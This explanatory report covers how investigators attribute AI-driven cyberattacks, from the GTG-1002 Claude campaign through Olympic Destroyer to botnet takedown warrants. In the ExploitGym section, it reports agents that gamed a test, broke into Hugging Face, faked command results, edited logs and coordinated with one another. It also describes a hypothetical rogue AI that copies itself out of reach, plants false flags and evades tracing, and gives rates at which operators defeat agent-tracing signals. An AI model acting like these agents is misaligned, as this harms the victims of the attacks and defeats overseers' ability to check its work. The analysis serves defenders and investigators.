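GTG-1002's operators controlled the campaign in the way that a manager who approves six large payments a year controls the spending, even if clerks do 90% of the work. The labour figure does show how much a few people could do. Klein thought the work would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. Anthropic later studied 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse and concluded that orchestration now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones better than technical skill does.

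### Why Anthropic named China and what its critics wanted to see

Anthropic stated with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but its November report gave no grounds for this. The Stack quoted a security consultant who complained that defenders had not received even an "attribution hint".

Klein and Graham gave some evidence linking the operators to China. Graham cited technical evidence from the network the operators used to disguise themselves, and targets that matched China's known interests. He also said the operators kept to the Chinese working day, including lunch breaks, and observed Chinese national holidays. Klein told CyberScoop that they worked from about nine to six and took weekends off, and that their infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups. He said he could not disclose everything.

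The timetable is weak evidence by itself. Taiwan, Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia are in the same time zone as China, and a group from anywhere could work Chinese office hours to mislead investigators. The holidays narrow the possibilities a little. The overlap in infrastructure is probably the strongest evidence, but outsiders cannot check it. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods and campaigns, uses the more cautious phrase "likely China nexus". China's foreign ministry replied that the country does not support hacking.

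Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would use a closely watched American model when they could build their own. She suggested to CyberScoop that they wanted Washington to notice. That fits poorly with their efforts to hide. Graham's simpler explanation is that they used Claude because it was among the best models available.

Other critics wanted indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can look for in their own records. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report contained none, that the techniques it described were all off-the-shelf, and that it offered nothing to act on. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that, without these indicators, defenders could not find out whether they had been victims too. BleepingComputer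 asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for coming forward, but wanted to know how often people had intervened and where the model had gone wrong.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had signed information-sharing agreements. One argument for keeping the indicators private is that the group would have learned from a published list how it had been detected. Baliga and colleagues found that better evidence helps a defender most when the attacker doesn't know about it. But a small manufacturer with no such agreement could not search its logs for the indicators, and the public cannot test the claim that China was behind the campaign or the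 estimate that AI did 80% to 90% of the work.

### Degrees of autonomy

"Autonomous" covers several different arrangements between people and software. The table sorts them by what people still do.

| Degree | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Ask a model for help and carry out the attack themselves | Hackers who pasted chatbot answers into their malware in March 2025 |
| Directed agent | Steer the agent from step to step while it runs the commands | The "vibe hacking" intrusions that Anthropic identified in June 2025 |
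| Supervised agent | Choose the target and approve the main steps | GTG-1002 |
| Delegated agent | Set a task and leave the agent to choose the means | The OpenAI test whose agents attacked Hugging Face |
| Uncontrolled agent | Nothing, because nobody can steer or stop it | A rogue AI |

An agent can move to a lower row of the table during an attack. For example, a delegated agent becomes uncontrolled if it copies itself to a server its operator cannot reach, and the operator may not notice.

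Software can also run without human direction and without any AI. In *Machine Speed is a lie*, MalwareTech, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry outbreak in 2017, notes that the worm is still spreading. His intervention disabled the ransomware, but nobody can call back the copies. Evidence that an attack ran by itself therefore doesn't show that a model was involved.

### Signs that an AI is at the keyboard

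Investigators use several kinds of evidence to tell whether a language model is carrying out an attack.

**Request rates.** At the peak of GTG-1002's campaign, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first published "thousands of requests per second" and corrected it the next day.) That is too fast for a person typing, but it doesn't establish that a model was involved, because an ordinary script can easily match it. The SQL Slammer worm of 2003 doubled the number of machines it had infected every 8.5 seconds, and MalwareTech calls generative AI one of the slowest forms of automation. Anthropic knew a model was involved because the requests were arriving at its own service. Even then, a rapid burst of activity between two approvals doesn't show who gave the approvals.

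Language models invent things, so an intruder that tries passwords nobody ever used, or calls functions that do not exist, may well be a model. A supervised agent could make the same errors as an uncontrolled one. An agent that retries an invented password for hours probably has nobody checking its work, but one with a careless supervisor would leave the same trace.

Models tend to explain each step of a program in neat comments, which hackers seldom do. Such comments suggest that a model wrote the code, but somebody may have asked a chatbot for it a month earlier and run it by hand, in which case the model was only an adviser.

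**Responses to planted text.** A defender can hide an instruction in a web page or a file, such as a request to fetch a particular address. A human intruder would ignore it and a simple script could not understand it, so a visitor that complies within seconds is almost certainly using a language model. This is the best of the four signs, but it shows only that a model is reading the page. The person who sent the agent may be waiting for its report. Asking the agent who sent it would not settle this either, since GTG-1002's copies of Claude might have sincerely answered that they were testing a client's defences.

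All of these signs are about equally likely whether or not somebody is in charge, so they don't help an investigator decide whether somebody is. If an investigator thinks an attack is equally likely to be supervised or uncontrolled, and 90% of attacks of either sort would show bursts of rapid requests, seeing such bursts leaves the odds at 50-50. But if 60% of supervised agents paused for nights and weekends, and only 3% of uncontrolled ones did, seeing those pauses would make the same investigator about 95% sure that people were supervising. The lunch breaks in GTG-1002's records may be better evidence of human direction than of nationality.

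Activity that follows working hours suggests human direction, but activity outside those hours is much weaker evidence of autonomy. An agent that works through Saturday night may have no supervisor, or it may have one who set it a long task on Friday.

### PromptLock and the matplotlib case

Two cases show how easily observers can go from "an AI did this" to a wrong or unsupported conclusion about the people behind it.

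In 2025 security companies and technology news sites spent weeks discussing PromptLock, which they called the first AI-powered ransomware. MalwareTech reports that it was a research project at a New York university and that nobody had used it in a real attack. CyberScoop describes what is apparently the same work, in which researchers at New York University used a publicly available version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. The people who announced PromptLock were right that it used AI but wrong about its purpose, which is hard to tell from code because a researcher's demonstration needs much the same instructions as a criminal's tool. In Baliga and colleagues' terms it was a false alarm. Searching for victims would have been a better check than studying the code more closely.

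In February 2026 an AI agent published an article attacking a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library, after he rejected its proposed code change. Nobody knew at the time who operated the agent. The operator might have ordered the attack, given the agent a quarrelsome personality and left it alone, or known nothing about the article. The text was consistent with all three, so it would have been premature to attribute it to a rogue AI or to a person hiding behind one.

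Even without knowing, the maintainer could block the account, answer the accusations and ask the site's host to take the article down. To make the agent stop for good, he needed to reach whoever ran it or the company whose model it used.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

*Who Owns This Agent?* offers a method for finding that account. It relies on the fact that many capable agents run on models hosted by a provider, so much of what they read ends up in the provider's logs. The procedure has four steps:

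1. An authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, plants a distinctive signal in something the agent will read.
2. It records the time at which the agent reads it.
3. It asks each provider to search its logs for the signal within a narrow window around that time.
4. A provider that finds a match has the session and the customer account, and can warn the customer, suspend the account or respond to a legal demand.

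The simplest signal is a random string, such as an invented reference code in a message. If the operator isn't trying to hide and the string reaches the model, the provider finds it by exact search. Any long enough text also works if nobody else's agent read it in the same period. In the matplotlib case, the maintainer's replies might have worked if the agent ran on a hosted model.

An operator who wants to avoid detection can have a program reword everything before the agent sees it, which removes exact strings. The researchers therefore also tested signals based on meaning or style, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a page. A single property is too common to identify anybody, so the authority secretly picks, say, five from a list of about 30, and the provider looks for sessions that contain at least three or four of them.

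They tried this on computer-generated conversations, real web pages and a hacking agent that attempted 15 custom-built challenges. The results below are for five planted properties.

| Setting | Found, no evasion | Found, operator rewords everything | Found, operator knows the list and rewrites each property | Unmarked sessions matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
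| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking agent | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Rewording alone did little to protect the operator. Rewriting every listed property worked well in conversations, but it also damages information the agent needs. In separate tests with six planted properties, this rewriting cut the hacking agent's success rate from 39% to 17%. An operator could instead discard every session that looked marked, but at the settings tested this would have discarded 43% of the hacking agent's ordinary sessions and 84% of ordinary conversations.

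The false matches are a bigger problem than they appear in the table. If 10,000 sessions were active in the window and 3.6% matched by mistake, the provider would have about 360 innocent sessions and one guilty one. That is a list of leads, and it falls far short of probable cause against any one customer. If the errors in each round were independent, three rounds with freshly chosen properties would leave fewer than one false match on average and keep the real session about 90% of the time. The errors probably would not be independent, since a session that resembles many of the properties once may do so again. The 3.6% is also rough, because it comes from only 150 unmarked sessions. The marked web and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

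The method requires model providers to keep logs of what each session read and wrote, with the time and the account, at least for a while. Searching for meaning instead of exact strings also requires a trained classifier that can run over every session in the time window. Providers have to verify that a request comes from someone entitled to make it, keep an audit record and hide the request from the customer. Several providers would have to take part, since the authority usually doesn't know which company's model the agent uses. They don't have to show the authority any unrelated customer's data, because the search runs inside the provider.

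A match identifies an account, which may be in a false name or belong to somebody whose login the attacker stole. But it also leads to the instructions in the session, which are the best evidence of whether a person was directing the AI. Anthropic could see operators approving one stage and ordering the next. This evidence is incomplete, because a provider sees only the messages that reach its model. "Approved, continue" could come from a person, a script or another AI, and an investigator might need the timing of the messages or access to the operator's own computer to tell which.

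The method excludes agents whose models run entirely on the operator's own machines. It would also exclude a rogue AI that had stolen its own weights. Graham told Congress that Anthropic could detect the group because the group had to use American systems. He said that if China had equally good models of its own, "We simply won't see the attacks coming."

### What the answer changes

Anthropic's account bans would have worked just as well against a rogue AI that still depended on Anthropic's service. The bans stopped the agents, but the human operators kept whatever they had stolen, and Anthropic found evidence that they had passed their access to other teams for longer operations. The operators could also return with new accounts or another company's model.

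Arrests and sanctions can add to the bans only if there are people to target. American police cannot arrest a hacker who stays in China, but sanctions may convince his superiors that the next operation isn't worth the consequences. An uncontrolled AI has no superiors to persuade, so defenders can only contain it.

Defenders can begin containment before they know whether a person or a rogue AI is directing the attack. They face a harder choice when looking for a person means letting the attack continue. Police sometimes leave a criminal server running for a while to see who logs in, which can identify a whole gang. With a rogue AI, nobody will log in, and the wait gives it time to copy itself elsewhere.

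Suppose the police can watch a server for a week before shutting it down. Watching has a net value of 5 units if people are directing the agent, because it may identify them, and does 30 units of harm if nobody is. It is then worthwhile only if the police are more than 86% sure that people are directing the agent. If they are 70% sure, which might be enough for a warrant to seize the server, they should shut it down, even though they may lose the chance to identify an operator.

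## Olympic Destroyer and the limits of inferring an attacker from motive and style

Investigators who cannot watch a server or search a provider's records usually ask instead who had something to gain and whose working habits the attack resembles. The attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics is a good test of both questions because the attackers planted evidence to implicate another country.

On 9 February 2018, as the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware hit the organisers' computers. Securelist's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* reports that display monitors and Wi-Fi failed and the Olympic website went down, so visitors could not print their tickets. Talos, Cisco's security research group, reported that the organisers recovered within about 12 hours. The organisers confirmed a cyberattack on 11 February but named no suspect, and they had not needed to identify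 one to restore their systems.

### Clues that pointed to three countries

By the end of February, researchers had found similarities between the malware, which they called Olympic Destroyer, and the work of hackers from North Korea, China and Russia. In a second post, Talos went through the candidates, including the North Korean state group Lazarus and the Chinese state groups APT3 and APT10.

| Clue in Olympic Destroyer | Whose work it resembled | Another explanation |
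|---|---|---|
| It looks for a file called evtchk.txt, and malware from a Bangladeshi bank robbery used evtchk.bat | Lazarus | Researchers had published the file name |
| It wipes only the first 4,096 bytes of large files | Lazarus | Researchers had published the routine |
| It shares 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool | APT3 | The tool is based on Mimikatz, a free program |
| It creates encryption keys with a function known from only one group | APT10 | Talos offered none |
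| It spreads through Windows' own administration tools and passes on stolen passwords as NotPetya did | NotPetya's authors | Anyone could have studied NotPetya |

The malware also loaded pieces of a well-known Windows exploit but never used them. Talos thought they might be a trap for analysts or the remains of an unfinished feature. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* found small overlaps with many unrelated groups and concluded that the overlaps didn't help identify the author. Talos also declined to name anyone. It noted that agencies with informants or intercepted messages might know more but were the least likely to share it.

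Kaspersky had found what looked like a much stronger clue in the Rich header, a short record that Microsoft's tools write into a Windows program when they build it. The record lists which tools made the program's parts and how many parts each tool made. The header in Olympic Destroyer's wiper, the component that destroys files, was a "100% match" with earlier Lazarus malware and matched no other file Kaspersky knew of, Security Affairs reported. Kaspersky's preliminary conclusion was that Lazarus was behind this attack too.

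Kaspersky says its researchers took a second look because Lazarus's motives and some of its usual habits did not fit what they saw at an affected site in South Korea. They then checked the header against the program itself, according to Securelist, Kaspersky's research site. The header described a program built with Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft toolkit from the 1990s. But the wiper referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that toolkit came out, and it contained start-up code that only the 2010 version produces. When the researchers rebuilt the wiper's code with the 2010 version, they got a completely different header, because someone had copied the wiper's header from a Lazarus file.

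They also found a second copy of the wiper, uploaded from France to a malware-scanning service on the day of the attack. Its timestamp was 10:42, a little under two hours after the malware hit the hotels in Pyeongchang. This copy had a genuine header and lacked the usual 60-minute delay before shutting a computer down. Kaspersky believes the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to fake the header.

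Kaspersky noticed the match on 13 February but thought it too good to be true, and published its explanation on 8 March. Anyone with the file can repeat the check, so readers didn't have to trust the Moscow-based company. Proving the forgery removed one piece of evidence against Lazarus but did not show who had planted it.

### When Russia was named

The Washington Post reported on 24 February 2018 that American intelligence officials blamed Russia's GRU. A grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six GRU officers on 15 October 2020, and the Justice Department announced the charges on 19 October, RFE/RL reported. The British government published its own accusation the same day, according to *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a page by NATO's cyber defence research centre (CCDCOE). These formal accusations came 983 days after the attack, compared with 233 days for NotPetya.

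The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) covers attacks from 2015 to 2019, so prosecutors may have spent much of that time building the larger case. Two of the officers allegedly wrote parts of both NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer. If so, the resemblance to NotPetya was a real clue among the false ones, but analysts had no good way to tell them apart in February 2018. A grand jury needs only probable cause to indict, and the law presumes the officers innocent unless convicted.

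Prosecutors said the attack was retaliation after Russian athletes were barred from competing under their own flag because of a state-sponsored doping scheme. Silicon UK's *Olympic Destroyer Malware Used False Flags* shows that some people suspected Russia for this reason early on. North Korea, by contrast, had sent athletes and a senior delegation to the Games. Motive was therefore a better guide than code in this case, but motive alone would not have justified sanctions or an indictment.

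### What the two inferences assume

Talos began its review of the suspects by saying that "The malware did not write itself, the incident did not happen by accident". Inferring an attacker from motive or style depends on assumptions like these, which hardly needed stating in 2018.

Reasoning from benefit means listing the parties that would gain from an attack and choosing the one whose interests fit best. It assumes that investigators can recognise attackers' interests. States want secrets, influence or revenge, and criminals want money. An attacker with an interest that nobody has thought of will not be on the list, and the investigator may wrongly settle on the listed party that fits best.

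Analysts who reason from an attacker's habits look at its tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), meaning how it gets into a network, which tools it prefers and how it moves around once inside. They compare these, along with the victims, servers and code, with earlier attacks. The method assumes that a group's habits are hard for it to change, because people take years to learn their tools, and hard for outsiders to copy.

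Every report that describes a group's methods well enough for defenders to recognise them also makes those methods easier to imitate. Suppose an analyst thinks Lazarus and some other group are equally likely to have written a wiper, and expects any Lazarus wiper to carry the telltale header. If one in ten other groups would copy the header, finding it raises the probability of Lazarus to about 91%. If half of them would, it rises only to 67%. The match is equally exact in both cases, so the analyst has to judge how many other groups could have copied the header and would have wanted to.

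### A motive that nobody would have listed

Investigators who considered only hostile states, criminals and disgruntled employees would have missed the motive of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a string of characters, called a flag, to prove it. The test's designers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which nobody could exploit the specified flaw.

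Greenblatt and two METR researchers found that the agents worked out within hours how to generate the flag for any task. But the agents had read the paper describing the test, and believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the flag and reject it if they had cheated. Hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, hoping that records of other test runs there would show how the scoring worked. The investigators concluded that learning this was the main motive for the attack, ahead of stealing answers. As far as they could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents expected.

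The agents also did not always act in their own interest. Some sacrificed their chance of passing so that the others could learn from an experiment. Some joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help other agents, although they recognised that it was outside their task. Asking who benefited would not have led to OpenAI, because a developer learns nothing useful from a test on which its model cheats.

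This account of the motive rests on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. The investigators used AI models, which they say are often unreliable, to sort most of the material, and the written reasoning may not fully explain why the agents acted. Hugging Face, which could see only what the agents did, concluded that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, according to the extract in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation. This partly agrees with Greenblatt's account, which lists solutions to particular tasks among the agents' lesser reasons.

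Motive could still have helped Hugging Face if it had started with the data the agents took. The only customer content they opened was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym and a related test. The most obvious person to want a test's solutions is someone taking it, which points to organisations that test AI models on hacking tasks and to individuals who wanted a high score. Hugging Face had also noticed that the attackers' software resembled a security-research tool. An investigator who put these clues together would have suspected an AI developer, even if they got the exact motive slightly wrong.

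It would not have been clear which developer was responsible. If ten organisations had been running the test that week and nothing else set them apart, each would have had at most a 10% chance of being responsible. That is far too low to accuse any of them, but high enough to justify calling all ten. Hugging Face also had to reconstruct the attack before it could use the clue, and on 16 July it was still working out whether the agents had touched any customer's data.

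The Medicare break-in would have allowed a similar inference. The intruder took unpublished figures from a government statistics portal, so an investigator might have looked for someone researching health spending. An agent that attacks to complete a task is likely to take what the task requires, so its choice of data can reveal the task. This method works less well against a rogue AI with its own plans, which may steal passwords and computing power that would be useful for almost anything.

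### AI agents imitating known hacking groups

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, tested how well AI agents can copy the habits of hacking groups. An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled and patient group, often a state's. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions based on the public MITRE ATT&CK profile of one of five groups: APT28, APT29 and APT44 from Russia, APT41 from China, and Lazarus. The five included APT44, the GRU unit charged over the 2018 Olympics attack, and Lazarus, the group it allegedly framed.

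Each imitation attacked two simulated networks, one resembling a company's and the other modelled on a hospital operator and a government agency. An AI defender had a 30-minute head start to secure the network, and then attacker and defender worked against each other for about five and a half hours. Using two different defender models brought the total to 20 runs. The attackers took over two to 12 machines in each of the ten company runs. In the other ten, barriers between parts of the network kept them out of almost everything.

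In the company runs, between 55% and 80% of the techniques an agent used appeared in the official profile of the group it was imitating.

| Group imitated | Techniques used | Found in the group's profile | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| APT44 | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus | 38 | 21 | 55% |

Balassone and colleagues conclude that analysts could plausibly mistake such agents for the real groups, and that individuals can now imitate a state's hackers. But they also write that the agents bore little resemblance to their assigned groups and were too generic for a defender to tell apart. The agents used only 4% to 34% of the techniques in each profile that were possible on the simulated networks.

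A convincing imitation may lead a government to punish the wrong country, whereas a merely generic one gives investigators no basis for naming anybody, which delays a response but doesn't direct it at an innocent party.

The results support the generic reading better. In all 20 runs, the agents began by scanning for machines, looking for services running on them and guessing passwords. In eight of the ten company runs, they took over the defender's own monitoring software and used it to control other machines, a tactic in none of the five profiles. Balassone and colleagues say the imitations diverged later: APT28's logged in with stolen password data, APT29's tricked a central server into handing over everyone's, and APT41's captured passwords as people typed them. But in their record of the runs, other imitations did each of these things too.

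The share of matching techniques is a poor measure of whether anyone would be fooled. Suppose eight of an agent's ten techniques are in APT29's profile, an 80% match. If seven of the ten are also in APT28's profile, an analyst has little reason to prefer one group to the other. The published percentages compare each imitation only with the group it was copying. A better test would compare it with all five groups, include an agent that had no group to imitate, and ask analysts to guess which group, if any, each agent was imitating.

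The identical openings are also weaker evidence against TTP-based attribution than they seem. The official profiles of the five real groups all include those opening techniques, so an analyst could never have used them to tell the groups apart. Human hackers facing an unfamiliar network would probably begin similarly.

None of the agents wrote custom malware, encrypted the channel they used to control machines, or cleaned up their traces. Real groups do all three, and custom code first suggested Lazarus in 2018. The defender detected the agent imitating APT29, a group known for stealth, because it guessed passwords. An analyst who knew APT29 well might have found that as suspicious as Kaspersky found the mismatched header. The study also leaves out the choice of victim and the reuse of servers from earlier attacks, which analysts rely on too.

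All 20 runs used one attacking model and one set of supporting software, made by Alias Robotics, the security company where most of the researchers work. A preliminary check with different software reproduced the results for two of the five groups. MITRE lists more than 140 groups, so it is too early to say how general the results are. They still show that a person with access to a good model can get an agent to adopt much of a group's published repertoire just by describing it. This used to take a team with experience of that group.

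### If an AI plants the evidence

The agents in *Synthetic APTs* imitated hacking groups when told to. A rogue AI might choose to do the same, because investigators looking for North Koreans would not be looking for its servers. The forgers in 2018 had to know about an obscure header in Windows program files and guess that researchers would check it. A language model that has read the research would know about it too. It could also rebuild a forged file and compare the headers before using it, which would avoid the mistake that gave Olympic Destroyer away.

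Agents have already tried to falsify evidence about themselves. At least 96 of the transcripts that Greenblatt and the METR researchers studied, about 7%, contained faked results, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the fakes they noticed were small, obvious tests, though they could not rule out subtler ones. The agents' written reasoning about altering their records was aimed at the scoring program, not at human investigators. Hugging Face also mentioned "decoy activity" in the attackers' log but did not say what it was.

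Some agents edited the log files on their own machines, although they had correctly worked out that the real record was elsewhere. They could change only the evidence within their reach, and an attacker planting a false flag has the same limit. The attacker can easily choose file names, code, tools and working hours, but would have much more trouble faking another group's unpublished malware, control of a server the group has used before, or the account records of a developer or cloud company. Investigators who suspect an AI should therefore give more weight to evidence held by somebody the AI has not broken into, and the least weight to anything that a published report had already described.

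A false flag that survives for only a few weeks can still do harm. Talos warned that a culprit can cite other people's mistaken accusations when it denies an attack. A rogue AI has no reputation to protect, but it would gain time while governments argued. A planted link to China could have turned RAND's players against the country whose help they wanted. Defenders can limit the damage without waiting for attribution, as the Olympic organisers did when they repaired their systems before anyone was accused.

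### Computing power and money as a motive

A rogue AI may have goals that nobody can guess, but it still needs computers to run on and will often need money to pay for them. Analysts could reason from these needs and expect it to go after cloud accounts, specialised AI chips, login credentials and cryptocurrency.

The Hugging Face attack partly supports this idea. The agents worked from a hacked computer at another company, collected cloud credentials, and in some cases joined the attack to get shared equipment or logins. Greenblatt does not list money among their reasons. The agents also seem to have wanted these resources to cheat on the test, not to keep themselves running. Most of the attack's coordinators had stopped by the morning of 12 July because their runs had ended, and activity on the message board fell sharply.

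Criminals also want the money and computing power that a rogue AI might steal. Lazarus itself steals cryptocurrency, and other gangs break into cloud accounts to use or resell the computing power. Suppose criminals commit 1,000 such thefts for every one committed by a rogue AI. Based on the theft alone, the chance that an AI was responsible is then about 0.1%. If the stolen machines turn out to be running a large language model that keeps copying itself to new servers, and that is 500 times as likely with a rogue AI as with a criminal, the chance rises to about one in three. That increase comes from how the thief used the machines, which investigators can learn only by examining the machines, or at least their traffic and bills.

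Spending might also distinguish a rogue AI from human criminals. Criminals eventually have to convert stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money to buy things for themselves, and police often catch them when they do. A rogue AI might never need to convert it, because it could pay for servers in cryptocurrency. Spending almost everything on computing would be suspicious, though a small company that resells AI services could look much the same. An AI that earned its money from ordinary online work would be even harder to find, because there would be no theft to investigate.

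## Court-ordered botnet takedowns and remote-search warrants

Police can examine a hacked computer if its owner agrees, but asking every owner is impractical when hackers have infected thousands of computers and most of the owners don't know it. American judges have therefore let the FBI access such computers over the internet and delete the hackers' software, sometimes before the government had publicly named the hackers. If the same kind of order worked against a rogue AI, defenders could delete its copies from other people's computers without first establishing who built or released it.

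Most of these orders concern botnets, which are networks of infected devices that someone controls over the internet and uses for crime. The devices may be home routers, office computers or web servers, and their owners are usually victims. A rogue AI that broke into computers to run copies of itself would look much like a botnet, except that nobody would control it.

### Deleting web shells in April 2021

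Microsoft disclosed the attacks on its Exchange email servers on 2 March 2021. Thousands of owners then cleaned their servers, but at the end of the month hundreds of American ones still held web shells, small hidden files that let an intruder run commands from a distance. The FBI asked a federal judge in Houston for a warrant to delete one group's web shells. The agent's affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts, is attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021). It had to establish several things:

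- Someone had probably committed a crime. The agent listed theft of information from computers, intentional damage to computers, and conspiracy.
- The servers were "protected computers", which the law defines as computers used in interstate or foreign commerce. An internet connection was enough.
- The hackers had damaged the servers. The law counts any impairment of a system's integrity as damage, and the agent argued that installing a web shell was one.
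- The servers stood in at least five of the 94 federal court districts. The agent named eight.
- The web shells were evidence or tools of the crime, and the FBI knew where each one was. An attachment identified them by their file paths.

The affidavit also relayed Microsoft's view that the group behind the first intrusions worked for the Chinese state. The application would have met every item on the list without that sentence. The FBI did have to recognise one group's work, because the file paths and passwords it held were that group's, but a made-up label for the group was as useful for this as its real name.

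For each web shell, agents would enter the password, copy the file as evidence and send a command for the server to delete it. The FBI had tested the command on its own server and briefed an outside expert. The warrant let agents run these operations at any hour for 14 days. It did not let them take hardware, copy emails or other content, or change how the servers worked. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* (2021), the FBI also left the underlying flaws unpatched and did not look for other malware, so an owner who did nothing more could be hacked again.

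Server owners learned of the operation afterwards. The FBI had asked to keep the warrant secret until 9 May, in case the hackers altered the web shells before it could act, but it finished early and the government asked the court to unseal the papers on 13 April. The FBI then emailed the owners it could find and asked internet providers to notify the rest.

The court order is dated 9 April (The Washington Times, 2021), 38 days after Microsoft's disclosure. The judge's review probably took very little of that time. The government spent most of March publishing advice and waiting for owners to act on it. A scan on 31 March showed which web shells remained, and the FBI had its warrant nine days later.

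### From Coreflood to Rule 41

The FBI had first tried something similar ten years earlier, against a botnet called Coreflood that recorded people's keystrokes to steal their bank logins and had infected more than two million computers over nearly a decade. Nobody had publicly identified its operators, so the government sued 13 "John Does", the name American courts use for defendants whose identity the plaintiff doesn't know. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet* describes how the government then used warrants to seize the five servers that controlled the botnet and 29 domain names, and put its own servers in their place.

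Seizing the servers would not have been enough, because a computer infected with Coreflood kept stealing even when its controllers did not answer. The court therefore issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency order in a civil case, that let the government reply to infected computers in the United States with a command to stop. The command worked only temporarily, but it gave antivirus companies time to catch up. A preliminary injunction later continued the order of 12 April 2011, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size* (2011).

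Private companies can bring John Doe suits too. Microsoft, which had used them against the Waledac and Rustock botnets, shared technical lessons from those cases for the Coreflood action. A civil plaintiff has to persuade a judge that it will probably win and that waiting would cause harm that money couldn't later repair, but it doesn't have to show probable cause of a crime. It can name the defendants later or not at all.

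Search warrants were harder to use against botnets, because a federal judge could generally authorise a search only in their own district. In 2013 a magistrate judge refused the FBI a warrant to hack a computer whose location it didn't know, partly for that reason. Five months later the Justice Department proposed changing the rule, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure (Lerner, 2016, *A Warrant to Hack*). The change took effect on 1 December 2016.

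Rule 41(b)(6), which Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure* reproduces, lets a judge in any district where "activities related to a crime may have occurred" authorise a remote search of computers elsewhere. One of two conditions has to hold:

- (A) the location of the computer or data "has been concealed through technological means"; or
- (B) the investigation concerns a violation of section 1030(a)(5), the computer-damage part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the machines are "protected computers that have been damaged without authorization", spread over at least five federal court districts.

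Condition (B) exists for botnets. Condition (A) covers suspects who hide behind anonymising software. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* explains that investigators in these cases cannot tell which court to ask for a warrant. Condition (B) could fit a rogue AI that had spread widely, and condition (A) could fit one that was well hidden.

In a transcript published by U.S. Courts, one witness said the change would greatly expand a "controversial, invasive, and potentially damaging law enforcement technique" without regulating it. Operations since then have been narrower than the witness feared, largely because the FBI chose to limit its requests, which the rule doesn't require.

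The rule covers searching, seizing and copying, but does not mention deleting. The U.S. Department of Justice dealt with this omission in its operation against Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that had been hiding its attacks behind hundreds of hijacked American home and office routers. In an affidavit it later released, the department treated each router as an instrument of crime and asked to "seize" it by deleting the malware and blocking the hackers' connections. A judge accepted this theory without hearing an opposing argument, as is normal for warrants.

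| Operation | Hackers active since | Whom the government blamed | What the court allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood, April 2011 | About 2001 | 13 "John Does" | Telling infected computers to stop the malware |
| Exchange web shells, April 2021 | January 2021 | An unnamed hacking group | Deleting hundreds of web shells |
| Router botnet, December 2023 | Mid-2021 | Volt Typhoon | Deleting malware from hundreds of routers |
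| PlugX spying malware, August 2024 to January 2025 | At least 2014 | Mustang Panda, a group China paid | Deleting it from about 4,258 US computers and networks |
| Hijacked routers, April 2026 | At least 2024 | A Russian military intelligence unit | Resetting the routers' settings |
| Gootloader, November 2026 | 2018 | Unnamed "actors" | Removing malware from over 100 servers and seizing domains |

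Gootloader is the most recent of these. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) explains that criminals used the malware to break into computers and sold the access to ransomware gangs. The release attributes attacks on at least 44 American victims and about $28.8 million in losses to Gootloader. The operation was part of a week of action by police in nine countries, and Europol's statement on that week reported no arrests, according to Infobae's *Desmantelan redes de malware que robaban contraseñas* (2026).

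### What a warrant has to name

Three of the six operations went ahead with no culprit publicly named, because a warrant under Rule 41 does not require a suspect. A judge must issue one if there is probable cause to search for and seize a person or property. The warrant has to identify what agents will search and what they will take. The property can be evidence of a crime, something illegally possessed, or something a criminal used or meant to use.

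The owner of the property being searched doesn't have to be a suspect. The Volt Typhoon affidavit cites the Supreme Court's decision in *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978) on this point.

The warrant covers particular machines and the things on them that are evidence or tools of a crime, so there must be a crime. A crime was easy to show in the botnet cases, because the malware's author wanted it on other people's computers. It may be the hardest thing to show with a rogue AI.

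### The Morris worm and OpenAI's agents

In August 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier asked on his blog, Schneier on Security, why the United States wasn't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over the Hugging Face attack. He also asked how the case differed from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped the lab.

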